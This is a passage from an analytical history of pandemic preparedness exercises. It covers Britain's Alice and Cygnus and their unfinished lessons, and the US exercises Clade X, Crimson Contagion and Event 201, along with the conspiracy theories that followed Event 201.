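Cygnus was the second of two important exercises that year. The first followed a large outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in South Korea in 2015. In January, Davies (2016), then chief medical officer for England, wrote to officials that she had commissioned a one-day tabletop exercise on how the health system would cope with such an outbreak. It took place in London on 15 February.

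In the scenario, 60 pilgrims come home from Saudi Arabia, apparently well. Ten days later, three of them go to three busy hospitals with what looks like flu, and two of the three have already been to a large gathering at a mosque. The outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. *Exercise Alice* (2016), Public Health England's after-action report, records that the players agreed on who should be in command and how to treat patients, but were much less sure how to keep infected people and their contacts away from everyone else.

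South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, and the players wanted to know whether any of them had gone on to infect others. They also asked whether screening travellers at ports would help. They argued longest, without settling the matter, over whether contacts should isolate voluntarily at home or whether the state should force them to. Some suggested using hotels, as South Korea had, but others doubted that anyone had the legal right to hold people there.

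The report ended with 12 actions. Several would have been useful in 2020: a plan for scaling up laboratory tests, a briefing paper on South Korea's outbreak, a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation, a plan for taking samples in the community, and a live system for collecting data from contacts. Others were more modest, such as an instructional video on protective equipment. Of the 32 participants, 21 returned a feedback form, and all 21 agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim.

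The health department had commissioned Alice, so it was responsible for giving each action an owner. Hallett found that it never did. Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior civil servant, told her that officials had partly pursued some of the actions but had not completed all of them. The unfinished actions included the South Korea briefing and the quarantine plan. To reduce its workload, the department also paused a separate project on how East Asian countries ran quarantines, and it did not restart the project before Covid-19.

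The UK Health Security Agency, which succeeded Public Health England, defended its predecessor's record in *Freedom of Information requests* (2022), a reply that goes through the actions one by one. It lists four as outside Public Health England's remit and for most of the others points to guidance or procedures that already existed. It adds that Public Health England successfully managed an imported case of MERS in August 2018. On quarantine, it says that research had informed the guidance but that others were responsible for decisions about enforcement.

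This is a fair defence of the agency's readiness for one case, or perhaps a few dozen. It doesn't address the players' hardest question, and when an action fell outside one agency's remit, the department needed to find someone to take responsibility for it. In September 2020 the department conceded that a fuller understanding of Asian countries' responses might have led it to start building testing systems earlier. South Korea, which had expanded its laboratory network after MERS, detected and isolated Covid-19 cases quickly.

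### Exercise Cygnus

Officials began planning Cygnus in 2014 but postponed it because of Ebola. It ran from 18 to 20 October 2016, with more than 950 participants from the health department, 12 other government departments, the health services, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and six prisons. Eight local resilience forums also took part. These are partnerships of councils, emergency services and other public bodies that plan for disasters.

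The exercise was a functional one, in which people worked from their usual offices as far as possible, phoned and emailed one another, and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, chaired one of them. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine that had not yet arrived. The organisers called this close to the worst case, although even the higher death toll was less than half the 837,500 implied by the 2011 national strategy.

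Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), completed in July 2017, concluded that the emergency command structures were sound but that the country's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some organisations came to the exercise without plans, or with plans so new that nobody had trained to use them. Others relied on their staff's fading memories of swine flu. The 2011 strategy referred to organisations that no longer existed.

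Some of the trouble came from plans that relied on spare capacity elsewhere. The National Health Service (NHS) intended to free beds by moving patients from hospital into social care, but local officials doubted that care services could look after them. Participants also discussed mass burials, and rationing treatment across the whole population, with little idea of how the public would react.

The report set out 22 lessons under four headings. The government needed a single document explaining who would do what, which planners call a concept of operations. It also needed emergency legislation, a better understanding of how the public would react, and surge capacity in hospitals, social care and the services that deal with the dead.

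### The Readiness Board, 2017 to 2020

In February 2017 Theresa May, the prime minister, told a committee of ministers that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk facing the country. The committee, which never met again, agreed that officials should consider encouraging people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics and look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. Hallett notes that nobody at the meeting mentioned the central finding of Cygnus. This may be partly because the final report was still five months away.

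The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which the ministers had asked for, began work in March. Officials from the Cabinet Office and the health department co-chaired it. Its plan covered hospitals, social care, excess deaths, staff absence, a draft law, communications and local forums, all due by early 2018. It omitted the ministers' three ideas about controlling or varying the pandemic, which were probably the most relevant to what happened in 2020.

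By August, Katharine Hammond, the Cabinet Office official who co-chaired the board, was warning the national security adviser about "a lack of resource committed to the programme". In April 2018 Hunt and another minister told colleagues that much had been achieved but more remained to be done, and set out another year of work. The programme had already missed its first deadline several months before planning for Britain's exit from the European Union began to absorb the board's staff.

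Some useful work did get done. The board had promised to meet every six to eight weeks, and it met 12 times up to November 2018, about once every seven weeks. Officials drafted most of the emergency law, and more than 70 people from local forums attended workshops on pandemic planning. In September 2018 the NHS held another exercise, Pica, on family doctors and other primary care, which Cygnus had left out.

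The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board's twelfth meeting, on 14 November 2018, was its last for a year, although it planned to meet again in early January. Britain was due to leave the European Union in March 2019, and Operation Yellowhammer was the government's preparation for possibly leaving without an agreement. According to the board's *Minutes* (2018), Hammond told members that this work had grown a great deal and would keep growing. She also reminded them that giving some areas priority should not mean taking it away from others, although there were no extra staff to make that possible.

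In January 2019 the Cabinet Office's emergency planners put preparations for a no-deal Brexit first and paused nearly everything else. Officials did not send ministers the progress report due in March. Local forums also shifted their planning and exercises to no deal. Scotland's equivalent board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019, and Northern Ireland suspended its work on health and social care for the rest of the year.

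The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board finally met again on 27 November 2019. Its paper for the meeting, *Work Programme Forward Look* (2019), shows that the update of the 2011 strategy had not progressed since officials first asked for contributions a year earlier. There were no plans to produce guidance for adult social care. That month, adult social care came first on another health department board's list of work "not prioritised for the next 6 months", openDemocracy reported.

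The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board considered another exercise as a remedy. According to its *Minutes* (2019), an official from the work and pensions department recalled that earlier exercises had driven progress, but the Ministry of Defence's representative thought this a costly way to add momentum. Most members were in favour, and the board proposed holding a new influenza exercise in March or April 2020. By its next meeting, on 23 January, a coronavirus was already spreading in China.

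### Fourteen of 22 lessons

By June 2020, officials had fully addressed eight of the lessons from Cygnus, partly addressed six and were still working on the other eight, according to a government progress table published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The table below shows the main results from that document.

| Area | What officials had produced | What was unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency law | A draft bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020 | Nothing major |
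| Hospitals | Internal briefing papers on surge capacity and rationing care | Guidance for hospitals, to be published when needed |
| Social care | A policy paper and a draft strategy for community care | Guidance for care providers and plans to expand staff and places |
| Excess deaths | A draft framework | The final framework, and enough capacity in some areas |
| Communications | A draft strategy | Messages agreed across government |
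| National strategy | Nothing new | The update of the 2011 strategy and the concept of operations |

Officials were a little strict in places when they counted 14 lessons as unfinished. They listed the strategy for antiviral drugs as ongoing partly because they kept it under permanent review. But they were generous elsewhere. They counted the lesson on hospital surge arrangements as complete on the basis of papers that the NHS had not published, and part of their evidence for other lessons was work done after Covid-19 arrived. The position at the start of 2020 was probably no better than the figure of 14 suggests.

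The draft law meets the tests for an exercise's influence better than almost anything the American exercises produced. Officials wrote it after Cygnus, in response to one of the exercise's main lessons, and no influenza pandemic occurred in between that could have prompted it. It was nearly complete when Covid-19 arrived. The health department had studied possible changes to the rules before the exercise, so the law cannot be credited entirely to Cygnus. It was also one of the cheaper items on the list, since it needed lawyers and policy staff but no new beds, laboratories or care workers.

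Ministers and officials described the progress more favourably in public. In May 2020 a health department official advised the health secretary that there were "no major gaps" in how the department had carried out the lessons (Dodds, 2020, *Future Handling of the Report into Exercise Cygnus*). The next month a health minister told the House of Lords that the government had accepted all the recommendations and taken them on board (Hansard, 2020). The Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* (2020) stated that actions on all 22 had been "taken forward".

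The two public statements could both be true even if the work was unfinished, because a department can accept a recommendation and take it forward for years without completing it. Dodds's advice is harder to reconcile with the progress table. Adult social care still lacked the guidance that Cygnus had called for, which was surely a major gap.

### What the exercises never tested

If officials had carried out all 22 lessons, Britain would have been better able to handle very large numbers of patients and deaths, but it still would not have had a system of mass testing. Cygnus started in the seventh week of its imagined pandemic, too late for the players to practise stopping the initial spread. The health department acknowledges that the exercise was not designed to find ways of preventing widespread transmission or to consider other kinds of pandemic.

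Alice covered contact tracing and isolation, but only for 50 cases. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England at the time, told Hallett's inquiry that the agency considered a few hundred cases a large outbreak. It had never planned to test or trace people on a mass scale, and nobody had taken steps to expand laboratory capacity for a surge. At Alice's rate of 13 contacts per case, even 10,000 cases would have required finding 130,000 people.

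Nobody at the health department or Public Health England combined the two exercises to ask how to slow a new disease like the one in Alice if it spread as widely as the influenza in Cygnus. As a result, before Covid-19 no exercise in any of the four nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown, so ministers had to work out these policies during the emergency.

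Hallett also criticised the choice of participants. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus, and local government had no part in Alice. For the inquiry, two experts on health inequalities, Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, looked at material from 12 exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

Influenza was a reasonable choice for the largest exercise, since it was at the top of the government's list of risks. But the subjects that exercise left out had been raised before. In June 2003, after SARS reached Britain, an exercise called Shipshape had drawn attention to contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment, spare NHS capacity and the need for a care homes strategy.

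Hallett concludes that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had tested its systems properly and acted on past exercises. This is convincing if those exercises include Shipshape and Alice, but less so if Cygnus is the only one considered. She recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, running from the first outbreak through several waves. The government held one, Exercise Pegasus, in 2025.

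### Priorities and no-deal planning

Hallett gives several reasons for the inaction, beginning with competition for staff. Emma Reed, the health department official who co-chaired the board, defended putting no-deal planning first. In ITV News' *Pandemic preparation was sidelined for no-deal Brexit planning* (2023), she describes weighing a "real and considerable threat" against the "risk of a threat".

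This made some sense, because a no-deal exit had a date, while insurers put the chance of a pandemic on the scale of 1918 at about 1% or less in any one year. An official who put the work off for a year would usually have faced no such pandemic in that time. But the same reasoning would justify putting it off the next year as well, and other emergencies kept occurring. Roger Hargreaves, a senior Cabinet Office official, told the inquiry that at least 32 emergencies since 2009, or more than two a year, had forced the department to change its priorities.

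Hallett treats no-deal planning as only part of the explanation. The programme was short of staff in 2017 and behind schedule by early 2018, and she judges that it would have finished late even without Yellowhammer.

Two ministers argued that the diversion had also helped. Oliver Dowden, who had been a minister in the Cabinet Office, said that Yellowhammer had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to pandemic work. Michael Gove agreed. The inquiry also heard that officials had learned more about essential supply chains, built closer relationships with industry and increased stocks of critical medicines.

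Both men had an interest in saying so, but the claim dates from before anyone knew of Covid-19. At the board's meeting in November 2019, Reed said that Yellowhammer had changed how government operated and that pandemic planners could build on it. In its progress table, the government also credits Yellowhammer with improving the flow of information between Whitehall and local areas.

No-deal planning therefore helped, but mostly with logistics, staffing and coordination. It gave planners no reason to build a mass testing system or work out how to quarantine thousands of people, and it displaced other work, including the guidance for care providers. Dowden himself put Yellowhammer at the "extreme end" of how governments move resources around.

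### Paperwork, memory and secrecy

Hallett also blames bureaucracy. She found that officials had produced long documents and new processes in place of the infrastructure that a pandemic would require. The concept of operations, for example, was the first main lesson of Cygnus, but officials left it until last. They would not write it until all four nations had agreed an updated version of the 2011 strategy, and they would not finish the strategy until every part of the board's programme was complete, so one late piece of work could delay both documents. In Wales, officials seem to have thought that they should wait for the new strategy too.

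Frequent changes of minister and staff made it easier to lose track of old lessons. Players in Cygnus had depended on colleagues who remembered the 2009 pandemic, and officials likewise had to rely on people's memories of the exercises. Hallett found that testing, tracing, isolation, border controls and spare capacity came up repeatedly between 2003 and 2016, but no organisation made sure that someone had dealt with them.

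Few outsiders could remind officials of the lessons, because few knew them. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body took legal action in 2020, and did not hear of Alice until 2022. According to Dodds, the department gave all participants the full report and shared the main part with other local planners through a government website. So the association overstated slightly when it complained, as Peters reported in *Lloyd*, that Whitehall had kept the lessons of Cygnus secret from local government. But the Royal College of Nursing and private care home providers did not see the report.

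Dodds set out the case for secrecy. Ministers and officials need to be able to discuss failures candidly, and publicity about extreme measures during a pandemic could confuse or frighten people. These concerns are reasonable, but they don't explain why care providers could not have received the lessons in 2017. Government lawyers thought the department had a 50% to 70% chance of losing if a tribunal considered its refusal to release the full report. The Guardian published a leaked copy in May 2020, and Hancock (2020) released the report on 20 October, four years to the day after the exercise ended. City A.M.'s *Government ran secret coronavirus outbreak exercise five years ago* reports that a hospital consultant, Moosa Qureshi, uncovered Alice through a freedom of information request. Public Health England had earlier refused to give details, citing national security.

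Hallett says only that wider publication might have prompted others to respond, and the American experience supports her caution. American advocates reported the decline in preparedness grants year after year, and Congress did little to reverse it. Still, British care home owners had a direct interest in a plan to send them hospital patients. If they had read the report in 2017, they could have told the government what staff, equipment and money they would need to take those patients.

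## Clade X, Crimson Contagion and Event 201 in the United States, 2018 to 2020

British officials kept their exercise reports from the care providers who most needed them. In the United States, by contrast, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held its next two pandemic exercises, Clade X and Event 201, in hotels before invited audiences and streamed them online. Between them, the federal health department ran Crimson Contagion with 12 states and kept the results to itself. The description "ignored warning" fits Clade X much better than Event 201, which took place about ten weeks before China reported a new disease in Wuhan.

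### Clade X

On 15 May 2018, ten people met in a Washington ballroom to play the president's senior advisers. Julie Gerberding played the CDC director, a job she had once held. Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), played the health secretary, and Susan Brooks, a Republican congresswoman, played herself. Two of Dark Winter's designers also took part. Tara O'Toole played the homeland security secretary, and Thomas Inglesby, by then the Center's director, played the national security adviser. About 150 guests watched, including officials from the White House, the intelligence agencies and Congress, and anyone could follow on Facebook. Inglesby wanted to "provide experiential learning" for the Trump administration's new decision-makers, according to *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* (Sun, 2018).

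In the Clade X scenario, a respiratory virus appears in Frankfurt and Caracas. German officials quickly isolate the sick and trace their contacts. Global Health NOW's *Clade X* (2018) recounts that Venezuelan authorities deny the outbreak, hundreds of people crowd into emergency rooms, and the US Coast Guard sees boats of sick refugees approaching Puerto Rico. When the advisers first meet, about a month in, there have been just over 400 cases and 50 deaths. They later learn that a group bent on reducing the human population built the virus in a Swiss laboratory. Its scientists had taken a parainfluenza virus, which causes respiratory infections, and added genes from Nipah, a rare virus that damages the brain.

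The players had to decide whether to ban flights from Germany and Venezuela, whether to send troops to help Jordan, an ally with a large outbreak, and who should get a vaccine first. Travel bans failed because half of infected people showed few or no symptoms. The players advised a president who never appeared in the exercise and who repeatedly overrode them for short-term political reasons.

When the Clade X exercise ended, 20 months into its story, there was still no vaccine and 150 million people had died, about 2% of the world's population. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) puts 15 million of those deaths in the United States. It also places the deaths within a year, but Sun and Business Insider both give 20 months. Many newspapers printed a larger number, which was a projection beyond the point where the exercise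 ended. Business Insider reported that the exercise's designer had estimated such a disease could kill 900 million people if attempts to make a vaccine kept failing, and some headlines rounded this up to a billion.

The two figures also can't come from the same death rate. Sun reports that the virus killed 10% of the people it infected, so 150 million deaths imply 1.5 billion infections, or a fifth of humanity. At that rate, 900 million deaths would require 9 billion infections, more than the world's population of about 7.6 billion. For deaths to reach 900 million, the disease would have to become deadlier, perhaps because hospitals had collapsed.

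The Center ended the day with six recommendations. The United States should learn to produce vaccines and drugs for new pathogens within months, support a stronger global health security system, and build a national public health system that could manage a pandemic. It should also plan how to use all the country's hospitals and health workers, develop an international strategy for dealing with research that increases pandemic risks, and prepare its national security agencies for outbreaks.

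Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* lists the Center's briefings on these findings to congressional staff in July 2018 and to the CDC in September. On 28 January 2019 Inglesby ran an adapted version of the exercise for a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the think tank where John Hamre had proposed Dark Winter. The players included Senator Todd Young, Representatives Brooks and Ami Bera, and two administration officials, one of them Robert Kadlec, the assistant health secretary for preparedness and response. According to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019), much of the discussion afterwards concerned the need for Congress to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act and to fund preparedness for several years at a time.

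Congress renewed the Act, and Trump signed the new version in June 2019. Clade X had little to do with this. Congress had already renewed the law once, in 2013, so another renewal was due, and Think Global Health notes that lawmakers were hearing testimony on new legislation by the summer of 2018. The three members of Congress who played in January had joined a commission on health security, so they presumably needed little persuading. Like earlier versions, the new law authorised programmes but left most of the money to annual spending bills.

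### The White House office

The players in Clade X all agreed that a single senior official, placed above the agencies and with direct access to the president, had to coordinate the response. A week earlier, the White House official who came closest to that description had left the government, and John Bolton, the national security adviser, had disbanded the official's team.

After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, Christopher Kirchhoff, a White House aide, reviewed the government's response and listed improvements for each department. Few of the major faults he found led to any action, according to *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a New York Times article republished by Pulse Uganda. The main exception was a new National Security Council directorate for global health security and biodefence, which Beth Cameron led under Obama. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser,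 said she wanted to "get it enshrined for the next administration".

In January 2017 Monaco tried to pass on her experience by leading an exercise about a deadly flu with Tom Bossert, her successor. About 30 members of Trump's incoming team took part, including the future secretaries of state, homeland security and energy. Bossert and many of the others seemed to take the threat seriously. By early 2020 almost all of the leaders who took part had left the government, including Bossert, whom Bolton had pushed out in 2018.

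Bolton moved the directorate's work into an office that dealt with weapons of mass destruction, which Trump officials described as a logical consolidation. In March 2020 Bolton wrote that claims that the change had damaged the country's biodefence were false and that "Global health remained a top NSC priority". The National Security Council said it still employed full-time pandemic staff, including an epidemiologist and a virologist. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, told Congress, "It would be nice if the office was still there". Trump said he knew nothing about the change and called a question about it nasty.

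The officials' defence is partly convincing, since the work continued and a small team can do it under any name. But the reorganisation removed the senior person whose main job was pandemics. Cameron told Scientific American that such an office could have helped to coordinate the American response, particularly on testing. A government scientist, speaking anonymously to the same magazine, compared the public health system to a working car and said that "if the driver doesn't want to use the car, you're not going anywhere". Cameron's claim is plausible, but nobody can show that the office would have overcome a reluctant president.

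The office's closure is the clearest case of the government disregarding Clade X. White House officials were in the audience, the players' advice contradicted what Bolton had just done, and the administration had 19 months to reverse the closure.

### Crimson Contagion

Kadlec's office was meanwhile preparing a much larger rehearsal, Crimson Contagion. It began in January 2019 with an internal tabletop exercise. A second tabletop exercise, for Chicago and Illinois, followed in April, then a seminar for federal agencies in May and a final functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. Twelve states took part, along with 87 hospitals, 74 local health departments and hospital coalitions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, and about 19 federal bodies. Staff worked from more than 35 operations centres, including those of the CDC and FEMA.

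In the script, 35 tourists catch a new H7N9 bird flu in China and fly home to several countries. One of them, a 52-year-old man from Chicago, comes home with a dry cough, and his teenage son goes to a large public event the same day. The exercise opened 47 days after doctors identified the first American case, when the country had 12,100 reported cases. The government held some H7N9 vaccine, but it didn't match the new strain and could serve only as a first, priming dose.

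The best-known numbers from Crimson Contagion are forecasts that the players received: 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead. The exercise lasted four days, so nobody played through a pandemic of that size. The forecasts imply that about 0.5% of the people who fell ill would die, a far lower share than in Clade X. They were also closer to what happened with Covid-19, from which the United States had recorded more than 586,000 deaths by the summer of 2021.

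Much of the trouble in the exercise concerned who was in charge. The federal health department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) attributes this to conflicting orders. A 2016 presidential directive let the department lead a pandemic response but gave it no way to assign work to other departments or pay them for it. A 2003 directive put the homeland security secretary in charge of domestic incidents. Some officials thought the health department led the whole response, while others thought it led only the medical side and FEMA handled the rest. Each agency sent its own briefing to the White House. Their computer systems could not exchange messages, so staff typed requests from one system into the other and then typed the answers back.

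The department was also short of money it could spend quickly. FEMA's disaster fund becomes available when the president makes a declaration under the Stafford Act, whose definition of a major disaster doesn't mention pandemics. Presidents had used the Act against a disease only twice, for West Nile virus in New York and New Jersey in 2000. An emergency request to Congress could take two months or more, and players estimated that manufacturing vaccine alone would cost $6.2 billion. The department therefore proposed a standing fund of $10 billion for vaccines and supplies. When Covid-19 arrived, it drew $105 million from its small reserve, about 1% of that sum. The planners had thought a nationwide emergency declaration under the Stafford Act unlikely, but Trump made one in March 2020.

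Even with money, the government would have struggled to buy what it needed. The United States could not make enough masks, needles or syringes, and it lacked some of the raw materials for vaccines. The department expected foreign governments to keep their supplies for themselves in a pandemic. It had never fully replaced the N95 masks it gave out during the swine flu outbreak, so the supply shortage was the most urgent finding.

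States had trouble getting the supplies the government did have. There was no standard request form, so some wrote their requests as essays. When nobody acknowledged the requests, states sent them again, and the duplicates slowed the process. One state asked for all the ventilators and vaccine it believed Washington had set aside for it, and the department refused after assessing the state's outbreak itself. The CDC advised schools to delay opening for six weeks, but some districts opened anyway. Chicago's health department estimated that closed schools would cost the city about $40 million a week, and state officials realised that some children would lose their only hot meal of the day. Agencies that sent staff home found they had too few laptops and too little network capacity.

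Some of this confusion came from the exercise itself. The CDC, for instance, did not use all its usual systems for sending out information. Other things worked well. The National Security Council held an emergency meeting online to follow the social distancing guidance the CDC had issued in the exercise, and 24 of the 29 invited agencies joined without serious technical problems.

### The flu vaccine order

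A draft of the after-action report, dated October 2019, was marked "not to be disclosed". Congress heard some of the findings in December. Kadlec signed his introduction on 9 December, and the report's cover is dated January 2020. The department released the whole document only in September 2020, after a freedom of information request.

In March 2020 the White House told the New York Times that Crimson Contagion had led to an executive order on flu vaccines, which Trump issued in September 2019. The subject fits, because the stockpiled vaccine in the exercise was a poor match for the virus. The timing makes the claim less convincing, since the order came out about a month after the exercise and before the October draft, and officials had probably begun work on it earlier. The White House also badly needed to show that it had acted when it made the claim.

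The order could not have achieved much by then anyway. In the passages that HHS cites, it required Kadlec's office to estimate the cost of expanding American vaccine production and of using faster technologies. This was sensible preparation for a flu pandemic several years away, but it didn't fund masks or laboratory tests.

On 10 February 2020, nearly three weeks after doctors diagnosed the first Covid-19 case in the United States, Trump proposed cutting the CDC's next budget by $693.3 million, or about 9%, while modestly increasing funding for its work on global pandemics. The proposal is consistent with the conclusion of Pulse Uganda's article that the thinking behind Crimson Contagion happened many layers down in the bureaucracy and never reached the top with any urgency.

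### Event 201

The Johns Hopkins Center held Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation at the Pierre hotel in New York on 18 October 2019. The name came from an estimate that the world has about 200 epidemics a year, one of which would eventually become a pandemic. Event 201 was the Center's first exercise to focus on economic damage, and about half of the 15 players came from companies, including Marriott, Lufthansa and Johnson & Johnson. The other players included a representative of Singapore's central bank, a deputy director of the American CDC and George Gao, the head of the Chinese CDC.

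Nearly 130 guests attended Event 201, and the public could watch the fictional news reports and briefings live. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019) had announced that the livestream would leave out the players' discussions, but the organisers later posted videos that included them.

The Event 201 scenario begins on pig farms in Brazil, where a coronavirus passes from bats to pigs and then to people. The designers based the virus largely on SARS, but made it spread by people with mild symptoms too. It reaches the crowded cities of South America, then Portugal, the United States and China. Some countries control it for a while, but travellers keep bringing it back. No vaccine can be ready within the first year, and the one available drug helps patients but does little to slow transmission. After 18 months,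 65 million people have died, and the pandemic is slowing because fewer people are left to infect.

In the first months of this scenario, cases double every week. At that pace, they would multiply 256-fold (2⁸) in the eight weeks or so that Crimson Contagion's players might have waited for money from Congress. In Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News from a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* (2020), Eric Toner, who led the exercise team, described the model behind the death toll as relatively crude and meant to start a discussion. The article judged the estimate of 65 million deaths likely to be far too high.

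The three organisers made seven joint recommendations. Governments should:

- agree in advance with companies on how to use their logistics and communications
- help to build up international stockpiles of vaccines and drugs
- keep travel and trade going
- pay for extra capacity to make vaccines, drugs and tests

Businesses should lobby for preparedness, international bodies should plan financial support, and everyone should work on countering false information.

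*Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap* (Pearce, 2019) reported that the organisers expected to publish these recommendations within weeks. Their footnotes show that they were still consulting sources on 5 December. They published the recommendations on 17 January, in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Call for Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020). By then China had reported the outbreak in Wuhan, and on 20 January officials confirmed that the virus was passing between people. The recommendations refer only to "the next severe pandemic".

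The table shows how long governments had to act on each exercise's findings before the end of 2019.

| Exercise | End of play | Findings | Time left in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clade X | 15 May 2018 | Published the same day | 19 months |
| Crimson Contagion | 16 August 2019 | Internal draft in October 2019 | 2 to 3 months |
| Event 201 | 18 October 2019 | Published 17 January 2020 | None |

Toner complained in March 2020 that governments had mostly ignored Event 201's recommendations. He was right, but the recommendations had been available for only two months, while the pandemic was already spreading. Even a minister who left the Pierre hotel convinced could not have built a vaccine factory or filled a warehouse by January. Most of the ideas were older. Clade X had called for faster vaccines and a global health security system, and Crimson Contagion's players had complained about supplies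 two months before Event 201. Governments can fairly be blamed for neglecting those earlier warnings, but they had little time to act on Event 201. Its failure to change any policy before Covid-19 is therefore weak evidence about whether such exercises work.

Running the exercise may have helped some of its organisers react sooner. On 26 January Inglesby posted a 25-part thread on Twitter about what governments should do in case nobody could contain the virus. He asked for vaccine development, more protective equipment and "very high numbers of reliable diagnostic tests". By then the American government's only public step had been to screen travellers from China at a few airports.

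### The scripts and the real pandemic

The exercises matched 2020 well in several respects. Travel bans let cases through, hospitals filled up, and masks and ventilators ran short. States competed for federal supplies and quarrelled with Washington. FEMA and the health department again disagreed over who was in charge, and school districts again set their own policies.

Some of these correct predictions were easy to make, because almost any severe epidemic will produce shortages and confusion, and Dark Winter's players had already argued over the states' powers in 2001. The specific predictions deserve more credit. Clade X's designers assumed that people with few or no symptoms would carry the virus past border checks. Kadlec's staff worked out which supplies would run short and why American factories could not replace them.

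The exercise scripts left out one of the worst American failures, the lack of working tests. The CDC began sending test kits to public health laboratories on 6 February 2020, and three days later the laboratories were reporting that the kits didn't work. Other laboratories had developed their own tests, but the FDA did not start to authorise them until 29 February. For those 23 days the country could do little testing while the virus spread. Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, who had taken part in Crimson Contagion, told Scientific American that everyone knew laboratory testing was complicated, but that simulations often overlooked it.

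The same magazine was only partly right to argue that the scenarios had also failed to anticipate leaders who reject expert advice. Clade X's fictional president rejected it throughout the exercise, but he did so offstage, as a fixed feature of the plot, and the players simply kept advising him. They never had to work out what a health agency should do when the White House stops the agency's press briefings, revises its guidance and contradicts it in public, as happened to the CDC in 2020. None of the Center's six main recommendations dealt with such a president. HHS came a little closer when it suggested, in a list of points about school closures, that future exercises should examine the politics of managing a pandemic.

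The designers were too pessimistic about vaccines. In Clade X, there was still no vaccine after 20 months, whereas British regulators approved two in December 2020. In *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed*, Stern identifies several longer-term omissions: the importance of mask policies, the political backlash against vaccines, the succession of new variants and the length of the crisis. In Event 201's script, the pandemic slowed after 18 months as people gained immunity, with no sign that the virus might evolve to evade it.

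Biosecurity specialists had ranked the United States first in the Global Health Security Index, so its poor performance against Covid-19 surprised many of them. In the earlier Clade X scenario, however, 15 million Americans died, which was 10% of the world's deaths in a country with about 4% of its people.

Even a more realistic script might not have exposed the testing problem. Exposing it would have required laboratory staff to make a new test, ship it and run it on thousands of samples, which participants in tabletop exercises do not do. Jennifer Nuzzo, who helped to run Clade X and later directed Brown University's Pandemic Center, told Stern that many of the failings arose because "we didn't functionally exercise enough of the capacities that we supposedly had".

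### The neglected middle game

Jeremy Konyndyk, of the Center for Global Development, instead criticized what biosecurity specialists did with the exercises afterwards. He divided the response to an outbreak into three stages, as in chess. In the opening, there are few cases and health workers try to contain them. The middle game is a long period with many cases and no vaccine, when a country needs enough staff and equipment to test and treat people and to find and quarantine their contacts. In the end game, there is a vaccine. Konyndyk thought the United States was strong in the opening and the end game but had given too little attention to the middle game.

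British planners had left much the same gap. Alice involved 50 cases, and Cygnus began with the pandemic already in its seventh week. The American documents support him too. HHS set out dozens of findings from Crimson Contagion, but none of the main ones concerned laboratory testing or contact tracing. Its proposed $10 billion fund was for vaccines and supplies, and the president's one order was about vaccines. Event 201's recommendations list tests among the products that governments should help to manufacture, but omit contact tracing.

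Clade X is less clear-cut. Vaccines came first in the Center's list, and Jim Talent, a former senator who played the defense secretary, wanted the country to "go from bug to drug faster". But a better public health system came third and a plan for hospitals fourth. Much of the scripts of both Clade X and Crimson Contagion also covered the middle stage of a pandemic, with schools closing and hospitals overflowing. Konyndyk's criticism therefore applies mainly to the discussion that followed, in which vaccines were a simpler goal than repairing thousands of local health departments.

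The emphasis on vaccines was arguably right, since they offered the United States a way out once it had failed to contain the virus, but they could not help anyone in the spring and summer of 2020. By early August, more than 150,000 Americans had died. Taiwan, which had no vaccine either, had lost seven people, equivalent to about 100 deaths in a population the size of America's. Taiwan had kept its outbreak small from the start, so it never had to manage the spread on an American scale while waiting for a vaccine, but it had practised testing and quarantine every year since SARS.

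### The conspiracy theories

Event 201 simulated a coronavirus pandemic in October 2019 and involved the Gates Foundation and the head of China's CDC, which made it good material for a conspiracy theory. By late January 2020, stories were spreading online that the organisers had predicted 65 million deaths from the new virus, as Snopes' *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* describes. In other versions, the organisers had planned the outbreak.

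The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied on 24 January that Event 201 had not been a prediction. It said that it was not now predicting 65 million deaths from the real virus, and that the figures in its model were not similar to those for the new disease. A week earlier, it had urged governments and media companies to find ways to counter false information before the next pandemic.

Event 201's timing and choice of virus are less of a coincidence than they seem. WHO alone supported 117 exercises between 2016 and 2019, more than two a month, so almost any outbreak in those years would have come soon after a rehearsal. A coronavirus was also a reasonable choice, because two others, SARS and MERS, had already spread between countries, and Exercise Alice had been about MERS. Event 201's designers set the origin on pig farms in Brazil, which suggests they did not know about the coming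 outbreak in Wuhan.

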